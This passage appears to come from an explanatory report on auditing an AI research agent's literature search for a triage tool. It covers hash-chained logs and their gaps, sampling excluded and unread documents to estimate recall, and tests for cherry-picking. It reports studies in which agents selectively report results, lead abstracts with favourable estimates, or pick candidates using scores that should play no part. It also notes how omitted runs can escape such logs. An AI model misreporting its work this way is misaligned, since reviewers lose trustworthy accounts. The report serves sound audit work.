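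*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a run with 1,000 events, at 512 bytes per event, produces about half a megabyte of records. Such a log holds a hash and a pointer for each document, and the text is stored elsewhere. The triage company's saved documents would take up far more space. At 2 megabytes each, the 150 documents the agent opened would need 300 megabytes, which is still cheap to store.

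The company may have to delete some of what it saved, for example because a document contains patient details. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so a reviewer can still verify the chain. The system records the erasure as a new entry.

### What hashing cannot show

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the recorded entries since an outsider received the hash. It can't show that the entries were true when the software recorded them, or that the log includes everything that happened. Suppose a company employee searches the incident database by hand, finds a dozen damaging reports and then words the agent's prompt to steer it away from them. The employee's search didn't pass through the recorder, so the chain is still valid.

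Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their system's goals. They suggest that secure hardware could one day prove that the recording software ran unmodified, which would make it harder to bypass. Wang and colleagues say that completeness has no agreed measure, because the missing part of a log is unrecorded. One practical test is to run the agent in a controlled setting where a second recorder captures everything, then compare the two logs. The hospital could ask for this test before the real search, though a good result wouldn't prove that the recorder stayed on later.

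The company could also leave out whole runs. The triage protocol requires it to list every run, but each run has its own hash chain, so omitting one would not break the others. Registering each run with the hospital before it starts would make this harder because a missing log would then be obvious, though it would not reveal runs that the company never registered.

Hashes can't restore lost material either. If the company loses its saved copy of document 97, the hash can only confirm whether a copy found elsewhere matches it.

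### A system that reports every run

Fujimura's system, published in October 2026, combines several of these protections. An AI coding agent chooses its own research question, carries out the study on public data and writes a paper. Its append-only records, kept under version control, include:

- plans, which the agent must save before the experiments that use them
- a timeline of events and every message from outside
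- each claim with its evidence, and whether the analysis was exploratory
- each call to an outside model, with the request, response and cost
- a list of SHA-256 hashes for the files
- one command that recalculates the paper's numbers, tables and figures without using AI.

After a pilot run, Fujimura preregistered the evaluation, including the hash of every file in the system and a rule to report every run that was started. After seeing the results of three later runs, Fujimura changed the plan to count the pilot as one of the five runs and dropped the last planned run. The paper discloses this. Comparing the files could confirm that the pilot used the same system as the later runs, but no hash could show whether the pilot's result influenced the decision to count it.

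The records helped expose selective reporting. A second AI model re-ran the first drafts of all five papers and reproduced their numbers. In one study, the agent's planned control tests with shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did. But the draft's abstract presented the main result without applying a rule that the agent had written before seeing the results. In another, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer could compare each draft with a plan written before its results, and the agent then corrected both papers.

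The system was cheap to run. All local computing ran on one laptop, and the one outside critique per run cost about $2, not counting the agents' subscriptions. But five runs are a small sample, and re-running the agent's own code can't reveal a mistake built into that code. As with any hash chain, whoever controls the only copy of the version history can also rewrite it. To use this design for the triage search, the company would have to record every ranked result and exclusion as well, and send the hospital the latest hash while the search was still running.

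## Sampling excluded and unread documents for missed evidence

A protected log lists every document that the triage agent excluded or never opened, but it doesn't show how many of them were relevant. Reading all 1,500 would take the hospital 250 hours, so it reads random samples and uses them to estimate how many of the 1,500 are relevant.

The first calculation of recall was based on knowing that 60 relevant documents existed and that the agent had used 30 of them. Suppose instead that the hospital knows only what it finds in its samples.

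### The elusion test

An elusion test checks a random sample of the unread documents for relevant ones that the search missed. The hospital samples 300 of the 1,350 unread documents and finds six relevant ones, an elusion rate of 2%. If the same rate holds for the whole unread set, the agent missed 27 relevant documents. If all 30 documents in the report are relevant, recall is 30/(30 + 27), or 53%.

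An elusion rate of 2% does not mean 98% recall. Ahmadia and colleagues call this confusion a common error and point out that the two figures have different denominators. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. Most discarded documents are irrelevant anyway, so elusion can be low even when recall is poor. In an extreme case given by Grossman and Cormack, 1% of a collection is relevant, and a search that finds nothing still has an elusion rate of only 1%.

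### Sampling all three groups

The figure of 53% rests on two untested assumptions, that all 30 used documents were relevant and that none of the 120 excluded ones were. A stratified sample tests both by drawing separate random samples from the used, excluded and unread documents:

| Group | Documents | Checked | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the report | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
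| Excluded after reading | 120 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Never opened | 1,350 | 300 | 6 | 27 |
| Total | 1,500 | 390 | 43 | 74 |

Each estimate is the size of the group multiplied by the share of its sample that was relevant, so the excluded group contributes 120 × 10/60 = 20. Recall is then 27/74, or 36%, and precision is 27/30, or 90%. Without this weighting, recall would be overstated at 27/43, or 63%, because the hospital checked every used document but fewer than a quarter of the unread ones.

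The separate samples also show where the agent missed evidence. It read and rejected about 20 relevant documents and never opened about 27 others. The hospital could also split the unread set into the 350 documents whose titles the model saw and the 1,000 that the company's software cut off. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol similarly takes a separate sample of documents that a keyword filter removed before anyone looked at them.

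### How far the estimates could be off

Another random sample of 300 might have contained three relevant documents, or ten. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of totals that are reasonably compatible with the sample:

| Group | Estimated relevant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the report | 27 | None, because the hospital checked all 30 |
| Excluded after reading | 20 | 13 to 30 |
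| Never opened | 27 | 12 to 54 |

The upper limit of 54 is the largest number of relevant documents in the unread set that would give at least a 2.5% chance of finding six or fewer in the sample. The lower limit is the smallest number that would give at least a 2.5% chance of finding six or more.

Recall is 27/(27 + 30 + 54), or 24%, if both groups are at their upper limits, and 27/(27 + 13 + 12), or 52%, if both are at their lower limits. This range is a little wider than necessary, because the two samples are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

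The elusion test alone gives a range of 36% to 71%, which accounts only for random sampling error. If the hospital read all 1,350 unread documents and found exactly 27 relevant ones, the range would shrink to a single figure, still 53%. A larger elusion sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the assumptions behind it.

### Why rare documents need large samples

Relevant documents are scarce in the unread set, which is why its interval is so wide. The approximate sample size for a large collection is

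n = ((1 − p)/p) × (1.96/r)²,

where p is the share of documents that are relevant and r is the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of the estimate. For a margin of a quarter of the estimate, r is 0.25:

| Share of documents that are relevant | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 250 |
| 2% | About 3,000 |
| 0.2% | About 31,000 |

The triage collection is small, which reduces the required sample size, but at 2% the hospital would still have to read about 930 of the 1,350 unread documents, so it might as well read them all.

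E-discovery teams often ask for a sample of about 2,400 documents because it gives a margin of error of "plus or minus 2%". Grossman and Cormack warn that this means two percentage points of the whole collection. If 2% of the documents are relevant, the margin is as large as the share the team wants to measure. Measuring recall to within five points takes a sample of 385 relevant documents, and Ahmadia and colleagues correct the belief that any 385 documents will do. If 2% of a collection is relevant, the team would need a random sample of about 19,000 documents to get that many relevant ones.

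They also work through a collection of 500,000 documents, of which an early sample suggests 10,000 are relevant. Checkers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the estimated 10,000 as a known total.

When a sample contains no relevant documents, the Rule of Three gives a quick estimate of how many could remain: with 95% confidence, the true share is no more than about 3 divided by the sample size. If the hospital had found no relevant documents in its sample of 300, up to 1% of the unread set, or about a dozen documents, could still be relevant.

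Random sampling is also a poor way to find one crucial document. If the unread set contained a single report of a death caused by the tool, a sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of including it. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend extra keyword searches of the discarded documents when relevant ones are rare and someone can guess what they would look like. The hospital could search the 1,350 for "under-triage" and "delayed recognition". It should leave anything it finds this way out of the recall calculation, which depends on random selection.

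### The dispute in e-discovery

Lawyers have argued over these two methods for years, usually about technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software sorts a lawsuit's documents by likely relevance. In the most common version, people read the documents the software ranks highest, the software learns from their decisions, and people stop when they are finding few relevant documents. This leaves the same three groups as the triage search: documents people accepted, documents they rejected, and documents nobody read.

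The best-known template for sampling accepted, rejected and unread documents is a 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. It required a party that used technology-assisted review (TAR) to draw 500 accepted documents, 500 rejected ones and 2,000 unread ones, then give them to an expert without revealing which group each came from. A party that used only human reviewers had no unread group, so it drew 2,500 rejected documents rather than 500. The other side received a table of the expert's decisions and copies of any relevant documents that the review had missed, unless they were privileged. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) link the attention the order received to the sensitivity of disclosing such material.

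The order sets no minimum recall. It treats 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but a figure below or above that range doesn't prove that the review failed or succeeded. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or repeated what the review had found. For the triage search, missing one recall notice could matter more than missing ten near-identical audits.

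ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest, uses an invented collection of 5,000,000 documents to show how far apart the methods can be:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

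The elusion test alone gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. All three samples give 225,000/605,000, or 37%. (The article's own table misprints the total of 605,000 as 530,000, although its calculation uses the right number.)

The size of the gap depends on the harsh assumption that 40% of the documents people rejected were relevant. If the rate were 5%, the rejected group would hold 37,500 relevant documents and recall would be about 66%. The elusion test would still overstate recall, but by ten percentage points instead of 39.

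According to Forrest, two courts have refused to accept an elusion test on its own. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court rejected Uber's proposal and required the same three samples as in the *Broiler Chicken* case. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, a magistrate judge in New Jersey did the same in April 2025 because she was concerned that the defendant's method would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". But she was reluctant to impose a method on the party doing the searching, and she based her decision on the limited evidence before her, so the ruling doesn't establish that an elusion test is always inadequate.

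### Evidence from real reviews

Two studies of real documents support the critics. The first came out of an Irish lawsuit in which the administrators of a failed insurance company sued its former auditors for about $1 billion. A 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues used 169,000 of the case's more than 300 million documents. Forrest reports five results from it:

| Recall from all groups | Recall from the elusion test | Overstatement in points |
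|---|---|---|
| 65% | 94% | 29 |
| 69% | 89% | 20 |
| 24% | 40% | 16 |
| 42% | 67% | 25 |
| 55% | 91% | 36 |

Forrest presents these as examples of overestimation, so they don't show how large the typical error is. In a separate paper, *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, the same team (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues) similarly describes recall figures from elusion tests as "highly unreliable" and those from sampling every group as flawed but considerably better.

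The second study, published by the law firm Redgrave LLP in June 2026, used 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 people reviewed documents with Relativity's active-learning software. An elusion test on the documents the software had set aside found no relevant ones, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified them, and judged 73 to be relevant, of which the team had found 64%.

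That corresponds to 47 of the 73, which gives an interval of roughly 52% to 75%, far below 100%. The two figures are compatible because the team had read and rejected relevant documents, which the elusion test didn't cover. The study attributes the 64% to this team and its procedures, not to active learning in general.

Many of the people involved have a stake in the outcome. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand stricter checks, and advised those in the Uber and insulin cases. Grossman wrote the Broiler Chicken protocol as the court's special master (an expert appointed to oversee part of a case). She and Gordon Cormack also developed the software that the Irish project tested against a commercial rival. The 2024 paper doesn't name that rival, but Forrest identifies it as Relativity. Most of the people who wrote Ahmadia and colleagues' defence of simpler methods work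 for Relativity.

The Redgrave study has ties to Relativity too. Relativity's website published Keeling's *Results Are In*, a summary by one of the study's authors, and the study found that the company's newer AI product had a recall of 88%. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes Cimplifi, which supported the study, as a neutral participant. The gap between 100% and 64% reflects badly on Relativity's older product but helps sell its newer one. The arithmetic behind the criticism holds regardless of these interests, because a sample of unread documents contains no rejected ones.

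### The case for simpler checks

Ahmadia and colleagues list the elusion test as one accepted option, but for most reviews they recommend a single random sample of the entire collection. Such a sample includes accepted, rejected and unread documents in proportion to their numbers, so it avoids the elusion test's blind spot without the extra design and weighting that stratified sampling requires. The Redgrave study used this kind of sample to arrive at its 64%. The important choice is therefore whether to sample the entire collection, with either a simple random or a stratified sample, or only the unread documents.

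They also apply the law's standard of reasonable, proportionate effort to the checking itself, so a routine employment dispute may not justify having an expert read 3,000 documents. Courts in some earlier cases, including *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* in 2018, have described elusion tests as useful.

Part of the disagreement comes from loose definitions. If the "discarded" documents include everything the review didn't accept, an elusion test covers the rejected documents as well as the unread ones. For the triage search, that would mean sampling from all 1,470 unused documents, which would close most of the gap. *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and colleagues, 2023) traces the many rival formulas for recall to conflicting assumptions about what counts as the software's prediction. Some of these formulas can give impossible answers. If the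 estimate from an early sample was that the triage collection held 25 relevant documents, and the agent then used 30, dividing 30 by 25 would give a recall of 120%.

A single random sample is less efficient than a stratified one when the agent used few of the documents. If the hospital drew 390 of the 1,500 documents at random, it would expect to find about 19 relevant ones, including seven the agent had used. The interval for recall would run from roughly 20% to 60%, compared with 24% to 52% for a stratified sample of the same size. Adding the used and excluded samples to the elusion test requires reviewing only 90 more documents, which takes 15 hours. That would be hard to call disproportionate when patients' lives are at stake.

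### Why checkers should not see the agent's decisions

The 390 sampled documents need the same blind checking as the exclusions, and Harbison and colleagues give a further reason. People who know they are checking discarded documents have an incentive to call as few of them relevant as possible, because every relevant one lowers the recall figure. They may apply a stricter standard than the original reviewers, even unintentionally.

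A few decisions about relevance can change the result considerably. If the company's own staff checked the 300 unread documents and accepted only three of the six as relevant, the estimate of missed documents would fall from 27 to between 13 and 14, and recall estimated from the elusion test would rise from 53% to 69%.

In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that recall estimates are valid only if the relevance judgements are independent of the process being tested. In the extreme case, a company that checked its agent against the agent's own labels would always find a recall of 100%.

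Independent checkers also disagree. Grossman and Cormack estimate that when one competent team labels documents relevant, a second would agree about no more than 70% of them. Even an excellent search may therefore score only about 70% against an independent expert, so the hospital should compare the triage agent's 36% with 70%, not 100%. In the Irish project, pairs of experienced barristers agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both reviewed, depending on the topic. At one stage of a four-person review, one barrister marked 99% of a batch relevant, while another marked 4% of a similar batch. The hospital can reduce such differences by giving two checkers the protocol's written definitions and having a third settle disagreements.

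Checkers make mistakes, so Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second round after the blind one. The checker sees the original decision wherever it conflicts with their own, may change their mind, and logs every change. This can correct errors, but it can also bias the checker towards the software's decisions. In the Redgrave study, the expert reconsidered 151 documents he had marked irrelevant after seeing the AI's reasoning. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If those ten changes were right, he had originally missed 12% of the relevant documents (10 of 83). Cameron objects that nobody established whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him, and that the study didn't test whether the AI's reasoning could also lead him to reject documents he had marked relevant. The hospital should therefore report recall from both rounds.

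### How recall shrinks from stage to stage

When a search has several stages, its overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, measured as a share of the relevant documents that reached that stage. If search terms find 50% of the relevant documents and the next stage keeps 70% of those, the overall recall is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

In the triage estimates, the agent opened 47 of the estimated 74 relevant documents that the queries returned (64%), then used 27 of those 47 (57%). Multiplying the two percentages gives 36%, as before. If the company reported only the 57%, it would be accurate about the screening stage but misleading about the search.

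Courts can make this mistake too. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2013 case about Biomet hip implants, in which the court concluded that the review had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". The search terms alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, and the later stages must have lowered it further.

The triage calculation also leaves out any relevant documents that the 40 queries missed, because it counts only the 74 among the 1,500 they returned. The Broiler Chicken order has the same limitation, because it assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete.

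### Estimating what no query returned

The simplest way to test the queries is with documents known to be relevant. Before the search, the hospital asks clinicians and the regulator for 15 relevant documents and does not show the company the list. Afterwards, 12 of them are among the agent's 1,500, which suggests that the queries found 80% of the relevant evidence. With so few documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 96%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because documents that experts can name from memory tend to be well known and easy to find.

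An independent second search gives a fairer test. The hospital's librarian searches with different terms and in different sources, without looking at the agent's queries or results. Suppose this search finds 40 relevant documents, 28 of which are among the agent's 1,500. The agent's queries found an estimated 28/40, or 70%, of all relevant documents. The company now has to consider the 12 that the queries missed.

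The overlap also allows a capture-recapture estimate, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If 70% of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably took about 70% of the fish in the lake. The formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of relevant documents in the two searches, m is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. For the triage search, N = 74 × 40/28, or about 106. The agent used 27 of these, so its recall across all stages is about 26%, down from 36%.

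The interval for 28 out of 40 is about 53% to 83%, which puts the total between 89 and 138. The full uncertainty is greater because the 74 is also an estimate.

The method depends on four assumptions:

- The searches are independent, so that finding a document in one makes it no more likely to turn up in the other.
- In at least one of the searches, every relevant document is equally easy to find.
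- The available evidence doesn't change between the searches.
- Both searches use the same definition of relevance, and the hospital can reliably recognise when two records are the same document.

The first two rarely hold. Prominent journal articles turn up in almost every search, while internal audits with unusual wording turn up in few. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall is too high. If the librarian had also relied on PubMed and searched for "AI triage accuracy", 36 of the 40 documents might have matched. The estimated total would have been only 82, even though the same amount of evidence was missing. The hospital should therefore treat 106 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

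Chao's estimator, a related method, allows for some documents being harder to find than others. With several searches, it adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of relevant documents found, where f₁ is the number that only one search found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If five searches found 80 relevant documents, 30 of them once and 20 twice, the estimated total would be 80 + 900/40, or about 103. The agent's 40 queries are far from independent, because it wrote later ones in response to earlier results. They are therefore a poor substitute for 40 separate searches, even though the log already contains the counts.

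Neither formula can account for a document that no search could have found, such as an audit that a hospital never put online. Finding such documents requires asking the hospitals that use the tool. Recall also doesn't measure whether the missing documents tend to be unfavorable to the tool. Checking that requires scoring the documents found by the samples and the second search.

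## Examining a record for cherry-picking

The hospital now has the company's record, the protocol and the results of its own samples, and must judge whether the agent's selection favoured the tool. It makes seven checks, starting with those that the later ones depend on. Before starting, it should write down how it will do each check and how large a gap it would treat as serious. Otherwise the hospital could cherry-pick too, because a reviewer who tries enough comparisons can find a slant in any search.

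| Check | Worrying finding | What it shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the record complete? | Counts don't add up, or the final hash doesn't match the hospital's copy | Entries are missing or different | Software lost entries, or someone saved the file in another format |
| 2. Did the search follow the protocol? | Five queries for contrary evidence instead of 15 | The company broke a commitment | The query budget was too small |
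| 3. What did the queries ask for? | 24 of 40 seek supporting evidence | The agent looked harder for one side | The field's usual terms come from developers |
| 4. Do blind checkers agree with the exclusions? | 10 of 60 excluded documents are relevant | The agent rejected usable evidence | Competent people disagree about relevance |
| 5. Does the missed evidence point the other way? | 81% of the used documents favour the tool, but only 28% of the missed ones do | Selection and results go together | Unfavourable studies are weaker or harder to find |
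| 6. Does the opposite hypothesis or ranking change the result? | The balance of evidence shifts | Wording or order steers this agent | Nobody chose the wording or order for that purpose |
| 7. Were there other runs? | The record omits three runs | The company could choose among results | The runs crashed or only tested the software |

### Checking the record and the protocol

The completeness check is mostly arithmetic. Query entries should run from 1 to 40. Removing 900 duplicates from 2,400 results should leave 1,500 documents, and the 30 used, 120 excluded and 1,350 unopened documents should also add up to 1,500. If entries 21 to 25 are missing, the hospital can't sample what those queries returned, so it should ask for them before going further. If the company can't produce them, the hospital has good reason to want a new search, but the missing entries don't prove that the company hid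 anything.

When comparing the search with the protocol, the hospital should note which side each departure helped. Suppose it finds five departures and all five helped the tool. If each had been equally likely to help either side, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of this happening. This assumes the departures were independent, which they may not have been. Running out of time, for example, could have cut short both the contrary queries and the search of the incident database.

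The hospital then reads the queries and has people rescreen the samples blind, as described earlier. The fifth check uses the missed documents found in these samples.

### The direction test

The people who judged relevance read copies with the figures for missed cases blacked out. Someone else reads the full versions of the 43 relevant documents and decides whether each favours the claim, without knowing whether the agent used it. In this example, every document either favours the claim or counts against it.

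| Group | Relevant documents scored | Favour the claim | Estimated relevant in whole group | Estimated to favour the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the report | 27 | 22 (81%) | 27 | 22 |
| Excluded after reading | 10 | 2 (20%) | 20 | 4 |
| Never opened | 6 | 2 (33%) | 27 | 9 |
| All | 43 | 26 | 74 | 35 (47%) |

The agent missed an estimated 47 relevant documents, of which 13 (28%) favour the claim. The report's evidence therefore supports the tool about four to one, while the evidence the queries returned is split almost evenly. Without the weighting used in the recall calculation, the share of all the evidence that favours the claim would be 26/43, or 60%.

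The table also shows where the agent lost the unfavourable evidence:

| Stage | Favourable documents kept | Unfavourable documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 26 of 35 (74%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
| Using after reading | 22 of 26 (85%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Both stages | 22 of 35 (63%) | 5 of 39 (13%) |

The agent opened favourable documents somewhat more often, but the larger difference arose after reading, when it chose which documents to exclude. The hospital should therefore look most closely at the agent's reasons for exclusion. If the difference had arisen mainly when the agent chose which documents to open, the rankings and snippets would deserve more attention.

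### How certain the result is

The estimate of 47% rests on only 16 missed documents. The 95% interval for the share that favours the claim is about 3% to 56% among the excluded documents and 4% to 78% among the unread ones. If both shares were at their upper limits, about 54 of the 74 documents, or 73%, would favour the claim. If both were at their lower limits, 32% would. Like the earlier range for recall, the range from 32% to 73% is somewhat too wide, but it also leaves out the uncertainty in the totals of 20 and 27, which are estimates.

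Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. If a document's results were unrelated to whether the agent used it, a gap as large as the one between 22 of 27 and 4 of 16 would arise about one time in 2,500.

A smaller gap would be much harder to interpret. If ten of the 16 missed documents had favoured the tool (63%), a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The samples would then be too small for the hospital to tell whether the selection was fair. It could read the other 60 excluded documents, which would take ten hours and remove the sampling error from that group.

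### Differences in study quality

The company's best reply is that the agent left out weaker studies. Unfavourable evidence about triage might come mostly from small hospital audits, and favourable evidence from large trials. The hospital can test this explanation by choosing a quality standard and applying it to all 43 documents. The person who applies it should see the methods but not the results.

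Suppose the standard is that a study followed every patient for 24 hours:

| Group | Meet the standard | Of these, favour the claim | Estimated for whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 20 | 16 | 16 of 20 |
| Excluded | 4 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| Never opened | 4 | 2 | 9 of 18 |
| All | 28 | 19 | 27 of 46 (59%) |

Among these better studies, 80% of the used evidence and 59% of all the evidence favours the claim. The gap has shrunk from 34 percentage points to 21, so study quality may explain part of it but doesn't seem to explain all of it. However, the 59% estimate is very uncertain because only eight missed documents meet the standard.

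The standard has to come from the protocol, or at least from someone who hasn't seen the results. Otherwise, the company or the hospital could choose a standard that makes the gap look smaller or larger. The hospital should also group documents that report the same study. Three of the unfavourable documents might be a conference abstract, a press report and a final paper about one audit, and counting each separately would exaggerate the evidence against the tool.

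Even a large gap among good studies doesn't prove that anyone intended it, because agents can select evidence for reasons unrelated to results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a research system called Agent Laboratory to pick four of 20 test datasets, listed in random order. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list. An agent with that habit would favour the triage tool whenever the search engine ranked the company's studies first.

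### Rerunning the search with the opposite hypothesis

The sixth check tests whether the company's wording or the order of the results could have produced the gap. The hospital runs the agent with the claim as the company wrote it, then with the reverse claim that the tool misses more of the serious cases than nurses do, keeping everything else the same. To test the effect of ranking, the hospital can put the favourable documents it has already scored at the top of the results in some runs and the unfavourable ones at the top in others.

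*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how much one sentence in the prompt can change an agent's conclusion. Agents analysed simulated investment returns and decided whether they could forecast them better than the historical average does. Some prompts included the claim that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and others included the claim that forecasting was very unlikely to work. The table gives the share of 160 datasets in which each agent concluded that its forecast would beat the historical average.

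| Model | Discouraging sentence | No added sentence | Encouraging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Many of the datasets contained a signal, but the encouraging sentence also produced more positive conclusions in datasets without one. These agents were analysing numbers, so the figures don't predict how far such a sentence would shift a triage search.

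A single rerun proves little, because an agent's results vary even when the task is the same. In the ten identical runs that Pykälä and Kaski compared, two reports typically shared almost no web addresses, and each new run added names that the earlier ones had not mentioned. Some of this variation comes from the search engine. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a research agent, reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results when sent the same queries twice within a short interval, and that the differences were larger after a week.

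The hospital should therefore compare the balance of evidence in each run rather than the lists of citations, and use saved search results where it can. It should also repeat runs with identical wording to learn how much the balance varies by chance. Suppose the share of favourable documents has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across identical runs. If the hospital runs the agent once with each claim, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a 20-point gap would not be unusual. With 20 runs of each claim, the standard error of the difference between the average shares falls to about three points, and a 20-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

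A clear effect would show that this agent is sensitive to wording, but the company may have put its claim at the top of the prompt without realising that it mattered. Finding no effect wouldn't show that the search was unbiased, because every run could rely on free sources and miss the same paywalled studies even when the claim is reversed.

### Choosing among runs

A company can get a favourable result without biasing any run if it can choose among several. Suppose that an average of 60% of the documents an agent uses favour the tool, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. If the results follow a bell curve, the most favourable of five runs will average about 72%, and the most favourable of 20 about 79%. The chosen run could still have a complete record and follow the protocol exactly.

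*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) studies a similar problem in data analysis, where researchers must choose which variables and people to include and which statistical models to use. It covers four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received a statement of the opposing belief. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

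The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two camps' results was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. Shuffling the immigration figures to remove any real connection with welfare attitudes reduced the agents' disagreement but did not eliminate it.

Reviewers passed most of the finished reports. An AI reviewer judged 137 of the 160 (86%) free of major methodological errors, and passed about as many from each camp. In a sample of 40 reports, 31 were each passed by most of the human experts who read them. These experts often disagreed, so a pass isn't strong proof of quality. Both the AI and the humans saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, not the 99 others the agent had tried. One agent's whole run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone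 could buy dozens of acceptable reports for less than $100 and publish the one that best suited them.

The logs showed how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents saw almost the same small negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and responded in different but defensible ways. The anti-immigration agent accepted it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and tried another method. The hospital could look for the same pattern in the triage record by checking whether the agent questioned the methods of unfavourable studies more often than those of favourable ones.

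Selection can also happen inside what a company counts as a single run. The AI Scientist v2, another system that Luo and colleagues tested, tries several experiments and picks the most promising. The researchers gave it sets of five candidates and, in some trials, reversed their scores on the final test data, which should play no part in the choice. In those trials the system chose the candidate with the worst training results 49% of the time, up from 0% with the original scores. The hospital should therefore ask how many times the company ran the triage agent, and whether the agent drafted several reports or searched in parallel branches within a run.

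### Asking about other runs

The hospital can ask the company to list every run, including trials and abandoned ones, and to explain why it stopped or rejected any of them. It can then compare the list with the runs the company registered beforehand. It can also check usage and billing records from the model's provider. A large bill would suggest more than one run of 40 queries, but the company may use the same account for other work, so the hospital would need to ask what the bill covers.

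If other runs exist, the hospital should look at the balance of evidence in all of them. A company that ran its agent five times and can show that all five gave similar results has a stronger case than one that ran it once.

Agents can also take their own repeated attempts into account. In another experiment, Liu told agents to report success only if the result would pass a 5% significance test adjusted for every model they had tried. False positive rates fell from between 20% and 41% to between 0% and 3%. But the agents also missed more real signals. Opus 5.5's detection rate for a weak signal fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. The instruction covers only the attempts an agent knows about, so it can't correct for a company that starts the agent from scratch five times.

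### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the results that acceptable analyses could have produced. They call this measure the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

Here t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a stated set of acceptable ones. If six of 200 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 2 × 6/200 = 0.06. The doubling allows for unusually low results as well as unusually high ones. Unlike a p-value, which reflects how results would vary if the same analysis were run on new data, the m-value reflects how they would vary across analyses of the same data.

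Human researchers rarely record every analysis they try, so the set of alternatives is normally unknown. Agentic Bootstrap uses AI agents to generate it:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers who believe the claim, disbelieve it or have no stated view.
2. Several agents work from each description, and software logs every analysis they try.
3. A separate AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors.
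4. The auditor counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one.

For the immigration question, the agents produced about 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed the checks. Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents' set, 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, which is consistent with selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried, so some may have looked extreme for that reason.

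A low m-value means only that a result is unusual. The unusual analysis may be the best one, and the typical analyses may share a mistake. The m-value also depends on which agents and beliefs the auditor includes, although a second set of agents from another developer led to the same verdict on 93% of the human analyses at the 0.05 threshold.

Moderate selection can also escape detection, so the m-value cannot replace a full list of runs. If a company submits the best of five typical results, that result will fall in the top 2.5%, and so have an m-value below 0.05, only about 12% of the time. The best of 20 will do so about 40% of the time.

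### Evidence from other studies of AI analysts

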